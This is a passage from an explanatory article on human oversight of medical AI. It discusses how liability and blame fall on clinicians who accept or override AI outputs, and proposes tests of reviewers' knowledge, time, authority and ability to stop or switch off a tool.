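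*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a similar warning from researchers. In maker-checker review, clinicians may approve outputs they doubt, or order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, says patients then face anxiety, discomfort and higher costs.

These experiments don't show that overriding AI is riskier overall. In all of them the patient was harmed, whereas a clinician who correctly overrides bad advice usually prevents the harm that would lead to a lawsuit. Participants also decided after reading a short description, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with each other.

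Jurors may also want to blame the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault in cases outside hospitals, such as lost data or a harmful weight-loss plan. About a third assigned some fault to the AI. When they learned that the AI could not legally bear any, they often moved its share to the victim and the person using the AI. In a hospital, the user would typically be the clinician.

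### Blame without control

Critics argue that clinicians take the blame for systems they can't inspect. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, note that NHS guidance requires a human to make the final decision. Many companies therefore put a clinician at the end of the process, and the clinician may end up "soaking up" moral responsibility and legal liability. They must either check everything, which repeats much of the work the AI was supposed to save, or give up some control and trust the software.

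In the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. The endocrinologist can accept the flag, which could lead to a needless biopsy, or override it, document the decision, reassure the patient and risk a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, adds that research shows clinicians are poorly prepared for the task. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that an endoscopist can't inspect the training data, change an update or independently notice that the software is getting worse.

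The reply is that patients need a particular person who must answer to them. In a survey cited by the same review, 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views, wanted a human in the loop in health care to ensure accountability. A named clinician can explain a decision, reconsider it and correct the record, and has more reason to read a document they must answer for. Without a named clinician, the hospital and the developer could each refer a complaint to the other.

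Both sides are partly right, because answering to the patient and paying for the harm are separate duties. Mrs Dunn's doctor should have to explain the missing ibuprofen and correct the summary. The doctor should also bear some blame if they had time to compare two medication lists and didn't. But if an update had started leaving stopped medicines out of hundreds of summaries, the developer and the hospital were much better placed to notice. Chan discusses changing who pays by making the organization liable or by compensating patients without proof of fault.

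Habli and colleagues also suggest letting software decide the cases it can handle with high certainty and leaving the rest entirely to clinicians. Nobody would recheck the software's decisions, so no clinician would be blamed for a case they never saw. The hospital and developer would then have to show that the software's decisions were safe.

### Four conditions a hospital could test

According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen want hospitals to apply their four conditions from the purchase of a tool to its retirement: knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. The conditions are more useful if a hospital can fail them, so each needs a test.

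A general course on AI is weak evidence that checkers have the knowledge they need, since 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias in the trial in Pakistan. The hospital could instead ask checkers which notes the tool reads and what it tends to leave out. It could then give them drafts with those faults planted and report how often they catch each kind of error.

A hospital can partly calculate whether reviewers have enough time. For example, if doctors who catch most planted errors need four minutes per summary, twelve summaries take 48 minutes, and a schedule that allows only 20 minutes is too short. The hospital could also plant the same errors on quiet and busy shifts. If doctors catch far fewer on busy shifts, the hospital needs more staff or fewer drafts.

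A hospital could test whether reviewers have the authority to reject an output by counting the extra steps and minutes that rejection takes. The endocrinologist in the BMJ example has to justify an override but not an acceptance, which makes agreement easier. Managers should also look for targets that reward agreement, such as the one naviHealth's staff allegedly faced, and follow up a sample of overrides to see whether clinicians suffered for them. A simulation could test whether a junior doctor rejects a wrong recommendation that a senior colleague supports.

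The ward should run a drill to test whether staff can intervene. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for health care facilities, says overseers must have the technical means to deactivate a system. A night nurse could try to stop a queued referral, recall a message and switch off the agent for a fictional patient, while someone times each step. A similar drill at the London practice that filed the false diabetes diagnosis might have shown how easily staff could save the wrong version. The ward should also work without the tool for a morning, since Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to have a substitute process ready if they take a tool offline.

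A hospital that fails one of these tests and carries on as before creates evidence against itself. This could discourage testing, which is one reason Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider legal protection for hospitals that share safety information. They also recommend that hospitals decide in advance which results would lead them to pause a tool, and that a separate team oversee the staff who deploy it. Otherwise, the people who chose the tool would also judge whether the checks on it work.
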